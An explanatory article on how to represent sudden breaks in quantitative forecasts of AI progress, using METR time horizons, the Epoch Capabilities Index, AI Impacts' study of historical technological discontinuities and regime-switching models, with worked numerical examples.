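# How to represent sudden shocks in quantitative forecasts of AI progress

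## What a sudden break is, and three ways to model one

To make a quantitative forecast of AI progress, a forecaster usually picks a measure of how capable the best AI models are, plots it against the date, fits a line through the points and extends the line. This works for long stretches, but progress can change suddenly when a laboratory releases a model far above the trend, someone finds a better training method, a government bans chip exports or an accident leads to a pause. Such an event is a shock, meaning that it moves the measured quantity, or its growth rate, further than ordinary variation around the trend would. The three main ways to include shocks in a forecast all start by modifying the same simple equation.

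### The trend line and its error band

The plain trend model is

y(t) = a + bt + noise

where y(t) is the measured quantity at time t, a is its starting level, b is what it gains per unit of time, and the noise is the scatter that remains around the line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, call the extension of such a line a naive forecast, which is fair.

Take an invented index with twelve quarterly readings. It gains 3 points a quarter, it now stands at 100, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1 point. The line reaches 124 in two years. A textbook 95% band around that forecast has a half-width of about

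2σ √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

with n the number of readings, tᵢ their dates and t̄ the average date. The 1 under the root covers the scatter of the new reading, and the other two terms cover uncertainty about a and b. For next quarter the band is ±2.3 points. For two years ahead it is ±3.1, so 121 to 127. That is remarkably narrow: the forecaster professes to know, two years in advance, where the index will be to within about one quarter's growth.

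The band is right if the process that produced the twelve readings continues with the same a, b and σ. A kind of event that never occurred in those three years doesn't contribute to σ or to the width of the band. If one did occur, ordinary line-fitting spreads its effect over the whole sample, partly as a steeper slope and partly as extra noise. The band is then too wide for quiet years and may still be too narrow for the next break.

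### What the time horizon and the ECI measure

Forecasters often take y from one of two measures. The time horizon comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve for the probability p that the AI succeeds on a task that takes a human t minutes:

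log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. People often misread a two-hour horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it describes how hard the tasks are, and an AI that succeeds on them typically finishes several times faster than a person.

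These estimates are rough. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Historically the error has been about a factor of two in each direction. This is a serious problem for detecting breaks, because a factor of two is one doubling of the horizon. METR (2026), in the release of its enlarged task suite, estimated one doubling every 131 days since 2023, so measurement error alone can make a model look four months ahead of schedule. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, since their errors are correlated. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, because too few of the tasks are long enough.

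The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale and k says how steeply scores rise with capability. A model expects 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own ECI. Epoch estimates every C, D and k together, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. The points themselves have no natural unit: Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory a gain of 10 points means the same anywhere on the scale, and when the index was new, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon.

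Either series can bend when the way it is measured changes, even if AI itself has not. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

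The slope of METR's line is better evidence than the height of any one point on it, because uncertainty about the human times affects the slope less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster who has to judge a break from the newest point must therefore rely on the weaker evidence.

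### Smooth on one axis, abrupt on another

Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 hours. On a linear axis, the growth looks explosive because the last step, 16 hours, is bigger than the entire rise before it. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances mean equal multiples, the same six points lie on a straight line. METR's usual chart is logarithmic, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. This choice suits the data, since an exponential function fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one did. In the trend equation, y should therefore be the logarithm of the time horizon, and b counts doublings per year.

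Steady progress can look like a sudden leap when it is measured by a single benchmark. Epoch's example compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the ECI rose by one point a month, models would go from mostly failing to mostly passing ARC-AGI in roughly a year and WeirdML in roughly three, so someone who followed only ARC-AGI would report a breakthrough.

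A logarithmic axis can also mislead. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. A modest improvement can move a model across the whole range where difficulty barely rises. The practical rule is to look for breaks on the scale where the past trend was straight, and to check any surprising jump on a second measure before believing it.

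### Four deviations that start out alike

Back to the invented index. It stands at 100, the trend gives 103 for next quarter, and the band runs to just over 105. The reading comes in at 106. It could be any of these:

- an outlier, a faulty or lucky reading while the underlying quantity stayed on trend;
- a temporary deviation, a real gain that fades, as when a laboratory ships a model early and its successors arrive no sooner than they would have;
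- a level shift, a one-off step after which growth continues at the old rate;
- a slope change, a lasting change in the growth rate itself, here from 3 points a quarter to 6.

With the noise left out, the next year looks like this:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 |
| Outlier | 106 | 106 | 109 | 112 |
| Temporary deviation | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
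| Level shift | 106 | 109 | 112 | 115 |
| Slope change | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 |

The forecaster wants to divide the 3-point gap in the new reading among measurement error, a step and a quarter of faster growth, but any division that adds up to 3 fits perfectly. Nor can the forecaster tell from the reading whether the gain will last. By the second quarter, a slope change (112) is easy to distinguish from an outlier (106), but a level shift and a temporary deviation are still only a point apart, which is the size of the noise. The forecasts for two years ahead already differ widely, at 124 after an outlier or a temporary deviation, 127 after a level shift and 148 after a slope change.

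The time it takes to detect a break depends on how much data arrives. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of progress and could reliably detect it within two to three months. Their simulations had a single clean breakpoint (the date at which a fitted trend changes level or slope), and they note that a real acceleration might be gradual.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back at a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra was unsure whether growth had recently sped up, so the forecast had a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. The long-run trend implied about 6.5 hours for a model released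 then, two and a half months after the previous leader. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. However, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the on-trend value, so the result could still have been an outlier. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR publicly urged readers to take the warnings about noise literally.

A similar puzzle appeared in the ECI in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 and exceeding the earlier trend for reasoning models. They call the result notable, but also "just one data point".

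The slope can also change without any single model standing out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps in that period.

### Where shocks come from

The cause of a shock affects how it should enter the forecast. A shock to capability, such as a new model or training method, moves y directly. A shock to inputs (chips, money, electricity) affects y later, mostly by changing its slope. Breaks in inputs can also be ambiguous. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity the world adds each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations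 of chips, which would make the slowdown a temporary deviation.

Shocks to permission, such as laws, court orders and pauses, change what developers may build, buy or release, though engineering work may continue. If a government banned releases, public models would stop improving while work continued inside the laboratories, and lifting the ban would produce a sudden jump from months of unreleased progress. The categories overlap, since an export ban is a decision about permission that takes effect by restricting inputs.

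Some shocks change what observers know. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusual access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but the report still concluded, in Newsroom America's summary, that AI might be speeding up AI progress there by a factor of about two. A week later Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, on the grounds that AI was already better at such research than Davidson had realised, and was improving faster. Davidson updated only moderately on whether progress would then feed on itself all the way to superintelligence.

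The report changed the best estimate of where y already stood and how fast it was rising, but no model became more capable on 5 November. A forecaster should therefore revise a and b rather than add a future jump, which would put progress that has already happened in the wrong year.

### Three families of models

A jump process keeps the smooth trend and adds steps of random size at random times. The forecaster has to supply a typical size and a frequency, and can get the frequency from a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 3% a month, the chance of getting through a year without the event is 0.97¹², or 69%, so the chance that it happens within the year is 31%. This is a little less than the 36% you get by adding the monthly probabilities. A hazard can also change over time. For example,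 the chance of a new law may well rise after a serious accident.

In a regime-switching model, growth switches between several rates with stated probabilities. For the invented index, the rates might be 3 and 6 points a quarter. The forecaster can't observe the current rate directly, so they use recent readings to estimate how likely each rate is, then weight the rates by those probabilities in the forecast.

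A scenario mixture consists of several named futures, say "export controls tighten" and "export controls lapse", each with its own distribution and a probability weight. Each distribution is a conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated event does or does not happen. The overall forecast is the weighted average of these distributions, and it can have more than one peak. If the old trend has a weight of 80% and the doubled growth rate 20%, the mean for two years ahead is about 129, a value that neither scenario makes likely. Publishing the whole distribution is therefore better than publishing its mean.

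The plain trend line is a forecast conditional on no break, though people seldom label it that way. With that 3% monthly hazard, the chance of two years without a break is 48%. If every break would carry the index outside the supposed 95% band of 121 to 127, that band has only a 46% chance of containing the outcome.

The forecaster would then be badly calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that 95% bands contain about 95% of outcomes over many forecasts. This is very hard to check for rare shocks. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty independent events should see one of them happen on average, but has a 36% chance of seeing none, and would then score worse than someone who had called all twenty impossible. Forecasts of AI progress are also not independent, since one change of slope can make every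 earlier trend forecast wrong. AI has had only a handful of breaks, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to look at other technologies as well.

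## How often past technologies jumped: the AI Impacts study of 37 trends

Estimating a base rate for breaks requires long records of other technologies and a rule for recognising a break in them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) provides both. Staff at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wanted to know whether advanced AI is likely to arrive in a sudden leap, so between 2015 and 2020 they collected leaps from other fields, from shipbuilding to superconductors. They call these leaps discontinuities (here, "jumps"), meaning progress that arrives many years earlier than extrapolation would have predicted. A jump may turn out to be a level shift, the start of a slope change or a temporary deviation.

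### Measuring a jump in years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put the bounty at $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for a relevant quantity with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They never finished with around fifty of the suggestions, many for lack of data. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts 37 trends at the start and 38 in the statistics. The calculations below use 38.

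For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the quantity had been growing until then. They assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data were very clearly something else, and took the average rate between the latest record and an earlier one that seemed to open the current trend. Choosing that earlier record was a matter of judgement. One surprising record didn't make them adopt a faster rate, but two in a row did. The size of a jump is then

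jump in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value

Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The gain of 200 is worth 100 years of past progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden gain worth a century of past progress counts as a jump of zero years.

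The team called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

Superconductors show the method at work. These materials conduct electricity without resistance below some temperature, and the highest such temperature on record rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper reached 93 K:

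(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

After that, the record rose by 5.7 K a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. At that rate, the 58 K jump equals only about ten years of progress, but nobody in 1987 could have known the new rate. The jump also raised the average rate used to measure later jumps, so they counted as fewer years of progress. With the 93 K reading included, the average since 1911 is about 1.2 K a year, so a further gain of 12 K soon afterwards counted as 10 years instead of the 29 it would have been at the old rate.

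### Ten clear cases

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
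| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

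Another five events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, often by more than a hundred, but the trends were too noisy, short or sparse for Grace to find the departures clearly remarkable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump.

Whether a technology counts as a jump depends heavily on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the past trend in energy per weight, but not clearly ahead in cost. Penicillin is widely remembered as a breakthrough, but it produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis.

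Some jumps were also foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none of that progress could appear in the record for non-stop ocean crossings until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, so it all appeared at once in 1919. The ballistic missile is an even better example, because it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Grace argues that someone who watched rocket speeds catching up with aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump. A forecast that assumed a constant hazard rate would have ignored that information.

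### How the fitted curve changes the answer

The George Washington Bridge counts as a jump only if the earlier trend is treated as a straight line. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the calculation in metres. In feet, the record span grew from 577 in 1826 to 1,850 in 1929, or 12.4 a year. Two years later, the new bridge added 1,651 feet, which is 134 years of progress at that rate. But an exponential curve through the same two earlier records grows by 1.1% a year and puts the bridge only 54 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* acknowledges that the choice of which bridges count as jumps is not very robust.

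Ship size is the extreme example. The data in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) cover the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. With a linear trend up to 1804 and an exponential one afterwards, their tonnage made eleven jumps of more than ten years. The biggest came from HMS Warrior in 1860, at 77 years. The tonnage also fits a different curve rather well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

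Here c is negative, so 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when tonnage becomes infinite. None of the eleven jumps exceeds ten years when measured against this hyperbola.

The SS Great Eastern, an 1858 passenger ship of 22,990 tons, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. No long record of civilian ships was available, so the researchers compared it with the warships. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbola predicts infinitely large ships by 1869, so it can't show a jump of more than 11 years for any ship from 1858. A hyperbola that fits past data can therefore make a shock look small because it predicts impossible growth soon afterwards.

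Another way to gauge a jump is by how long the rest of the world takes to catch up. Sempere notes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899, 41 years later. Its gross tonnage remained a record until 1901. A forecaster in 1858 who extrapolated the exponential trend would have expected the record to last about four centuries. It lasted about a tenth as long because ships soon began to grow much faster.

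### Turning the list into an arrival rate

A forecaster who wants a rate from this history can use

λ = s × N / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ)

where N is the number of jumps above a chosen size, each T is the number of years one trend was under observation, and s corrects for selection. If the researchers had picked their trends at random, s would be 1. N should count jumps in trends rather than events, because the forecaster wants the rate for a single measure. The ten large robust events produced 14 such jumps. The pyramid alone counts three times, in three overlapping records of building height.

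AI Impacts published two rates that differ by a factor of five. Calculating jumps per year for each trend and averaging the results gives 0.1% a year for large robust jumps, while pooling the years from all trends gives about 0.02%. If the pooled rate covers all 88 jumps of ten years or more, as it seems to, the total is about 440,000 trend-years. Most of these belong to the altitude record, which starts around 350,000 BC, so the pooled rate includes a great many centuries in which nobody was keeping records.

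It makes more sense to take only the twentieth century. Six of the ten events fall in it, and they produced seven jumps, since the 1919 flight set records for both passengers and weapons. Thirty-eight trends over 100 years is at most 3,800 trend-years, so before any correction

λ ≥ 7 / 3,800 ≈ 0.18% a year

The rate of 0.18% a year is a minimum for the chosen trends, because the data for many of them cover only part of the century. The chess data, for example, begin in 1984. If the average trend covers 60% of the century, the rate is about 0.3%. Calculating it exactly would require the start and end dates of usable data for every trend. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only seven jumps. Even if the jumps were independent, the 95% interval around 0.18% would run from 0.07% to 0.38%. At 0.18% a year, the chance of at least one such jump in a given trend over a decade is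 1 − e^(−0.018), or 1.8%.

### Correcting for a search that looked for jumps

People submitted these cases because they looked abrupt, so the value of s matters a great deal. For the same reason, AI Impacts calls the frequency a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Working mostly from each technology's Wikipedia article, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had jumps that Sempere called big. If a third of those would pass as large and robust on closer study, which is a guess, that leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% for the AI Impacts trends. That would make s about a quarter and lower the twentieth-century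 rate to roughly 0.05% a year.

This correction is rough. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two percentages come from different stages of the same selection process. About 24% of technologies look promising, and 32% of those promising candidates had jumps that measurement confirmed. AI Impacts had also examined seven of the technologies that Sempere considered likely jumps, and had confirmed a large, robust jump in three. Using three sevenths instead of the guessed third gives 10%, which supports the guess, though on very little data. A bigger problem is that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover dozens of separate technologies. At least one of them is bound to jump eventually, so a jump somewhere in the category is weak evidence about any single trend line.

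Sempere also estimated that, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or from when work on the technology began, the average wait for the first big jump was 88 years, which implies a rate of about 1% a year. This average covers only the 11 technologies that did jump, and nobody could have identified those beforehand, so a forecast should also count the years of the other 38, which had no big jump. If each of them had 200 years in which to jump, the rate is 11 / (969 + 7,600), or 0.13% a year. Sempere's own estimate for large robust jumps, which isn't limited to technologies that jumped, is about 0.1% a year.

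Gaps in the records distort all of these estimates, both by exaggerating jumps and by hiding them. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, probably because nobody knows what came before them. The researchers also could not score a record with fewer than two earlier points, and they excluded some likely jumps by requiring a clear trend. Sempere was astonished that the fall in book prices after the printing press did not qualify.

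### What carries over to AI

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend, in 2008, stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, although that comparison rests on two years of earlier results.

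These results are weaker evidence of smoothness than they seem, because the study measures jumps in years of past progress, and a year is a large unit when progress is fast. With the time horizon doubling every 131 days, ten years of progress is 28 doublings, so a model that started from a horizon of 4 hours would have to jump to more than 100,000 years to count as even a moderate jump. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculated that a secret trillion-dollar project would have cost 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the day, but would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. The shocks that matter in AI forecasts are worth months of progress, and the study doesn't show how often those happen. Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps among the questions still to investigate.

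Sempere put the chance of a large robust jump in AI at 30%, with a rate of perhaps 2% a year if AI is a technology that jumps, but acknowledged that the adjustment from 10% and 1% was not principled. Counting by records instead of years gives a higher number. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. For an AI index that sets ten records a year, that would mean a 13% chance every year, about seventy times the rate from counting by years. This is surely too high, because the old records were often decades apart and each had far more time to contain a jump. But the historical data don't settle whether the chance of a jump in AI should be calculated per year or per record.

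Other patterns transfer more easily to AI because they don't depend on the unit. The 16 trends for features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Grace also found fewer jumps in measures close to an activity's purpose than in single features. This suggests that a broad index such as the ECI should jump less often than a single benchmark. However, the difference may arise because people are better at spotting abrupt changes in features.

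The most useful finding for a modeller is that most trends that jumped also changed growth rate at the time of a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Those 14 make up 70% of the 20 trends that had any jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the share of individual jumps that came with a change in growth rate must be lower, since many trends jumped several times. Even so, a model that always returns to the old growth rate after a jump doesn't match most of these 20 trends.

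## The 2024 acceleration: deciding whether the growth rate has changed

A jump often comes with a change in growth rate, so forecasters need a way to judge whether the rate has changed. The best test case in AI is 2024, when the ECI and the time horizon both seem to have started rising faster. For a long time, nobody could be sure that the faster growth would last. Many forecasts from that period were too low because forecasters hedged between the old rate and the new one.

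### Evidence for a break

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalise the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used two standard scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

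AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted parameters, which is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the bent one. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. These differences correspond to odds of about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1 in favour of a bend, which is decent evidence but well short of proof. When Epoch AI refitted the bent line to resampled data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

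Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This adds little, because they used an earlier version of the same index. METR's time horizons are a better check, since they come from a separate set of tasks. METR published these doubling times in January 2026:

| Models released since | Old task suite | New task suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
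| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the 2019 figure for the new suite uses their old estimates. The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, as expected if growth has sped up. For the period since 2023, METR's 95% interval on the new suite is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. The estimates since 2024 are much less certain, because the new suite covers only 14 models. Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate in METR's data and found one in October 2024, six months later than in the ECI, with growth about 40% faster afterwards.

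### Eight curves on four measures

A single bend is only one way for growth to speed up. It could also speed up gradually, and a gradual acceleration would lead to very different forecasts because it would continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves:

| Curve | Form | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each type of model |
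| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one bend | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gently |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The reasoning split has one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

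Epoch AI fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It judged the curves by their predictions, using expanding-window cross-validation. This procedure fits every curve to the earliest data only, for example the ECI up to June 2024, and measures how badly each predicts the later readings. It then adds the next reading and repeats. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose the error over the following six months as its main criterion. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by using only record-setting models or by filling in the days between releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

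Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test provides much stronger evidence for a speed-up in growth than for a new constant rate.

A straight line, meaning a constant growth rate, fit the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't trained for that kind of setting. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. So the acceleration may be real but limited to those kinds of tasks. WeirdML is weak evidence either way, though, because it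 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Its two lines show both a slope change, which more than doubled the growth rate, and a level shift. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other was at 132.6, so the level shift was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

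### A growth rate that nobody can observe

Unlike these curves, a regime-switching model gives the probability that growth will slow down again. Hamilton (1989) introduced the standard version in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* and applied it to American output. The economy is always in one of two hidden states, an expansion in which output grows by about 1.2% a quarter or a recession in which it shrinks by about 0.4%. An expansion has a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession has a 76% chance, so expansions last about ten quarters on average and recessions about four. Hamilton estimated these numbers from the output figures alone, and the recessions the model identified closely matched the official dates.

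Suppose the ECI grows either slowly, at 8 points a year, or fast, at 15. Assume for illustration that the chance of switching is 10% a year in each direction, and that a forecaster starts out 90% sure that growth is slow. Each year, the forecaster goes through three steps.

First, allow for a switch. The probability of fast growth this year is the chance that it was already fast and stayed so, plus the chance that it was slow and switched:

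0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

Next, compare the new reading with both rates. Suppose that the index gains 15 points in the year, and that measurement noise in the gain has a standard deviation of 3 points. This is realistic, since Epoch AI's intervals for recent models imply an error of nearly 2 points in each score, and a gain is the difference between two scores. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable this gain is under fast growth than under slow growth, is

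exp(−(15 − 15)²/18) / exp(−(15 − 8)²/18) = exp(49/18) ≈ 15

The 18 is twice the square of the noise. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.18 to 0.82 by 15 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, so the probability of fast growth is now 77%.

The last step is to forecast growth. The probability of fast growth next year, allowing for another possible switch, is 72%. Expected growth is therefore 0.72 × 15 + 0.28 × 8, or about 13 points, but the full distribution has two peaks, near 8 and near 15. Further ahead, expected growth drifts towards 11.5, halfway between the two rates, because switches in both directions are equally likely in the model.

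### How slowly the evidence arrives

The likelihood ratio takes a full year to reach 15. After t years, the two predictions are 7t points apart and the noise is still 3 points, so the ratio is exp(49t²/18) if the index follows the fast rate exactly. The exponent grows with the square of time, so the evidence builds very slowly at first. The table shows the probability of fast growth for two starting beliefs, ignoring further switches.

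| Time since the change | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 54% | 12% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 66% | 18% |
| 9 months | 4.6 | 82% | 34% |
| 12 months | 15 | 94% | 63% |

Measurements are noisy, so even if growth is fast, there is a 28% chance that the measured gain after six months will be closer to the slow prediction.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Ho and colleagues that their method detects a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Using data from many models helped, but they also gained speed by accepting more false alarms. When they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster gives an acceleration a 20% chance beforehand, and the method never misses one,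 the probability after an alarm is still only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

The actual ECI records show a similar pattern. This calculation starts from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. By June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised the record by 2.4 points, but the likelihood ratio was 1.0, which is no evidence either way. The first reasoning models raised the ratio to about 4 in September, and it reached about 80 by the end of March 2025. Much of that increase came from the level shift, which counts as fast growth in a model with two growth rates and no jumps. Without the shift's 4.7 points, the ratio after a year is only 2.3. In the spring of 2025, a forecaster who accepted that reasoning models had brought a one-off gain therefore still had little reason to believe that growth would stay fast.

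### Past breaks and future ones

Epoch AI's bent line describes a change in growth rate that has already happened. Extending its second half assumes that growth will stay at 15.5 points a year. The usual error band covers only uncertainty about that slope and the scatter around the line, so the forecast leaves out the possibility of another bend, even though the four years of data contain one.

A regime-switching model allows the growth rate to change in future, but only to another rate already in the model. A gain of 25 points in one year would favour the fast rate over the slow one by about 36,000 to 1, so the model would assign nearly all its probability to the fast rate. That would be wrong, because 25 points is more than three standard deviations above what the fast rate predicts. A third rate may already be necessary. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026)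 reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research.

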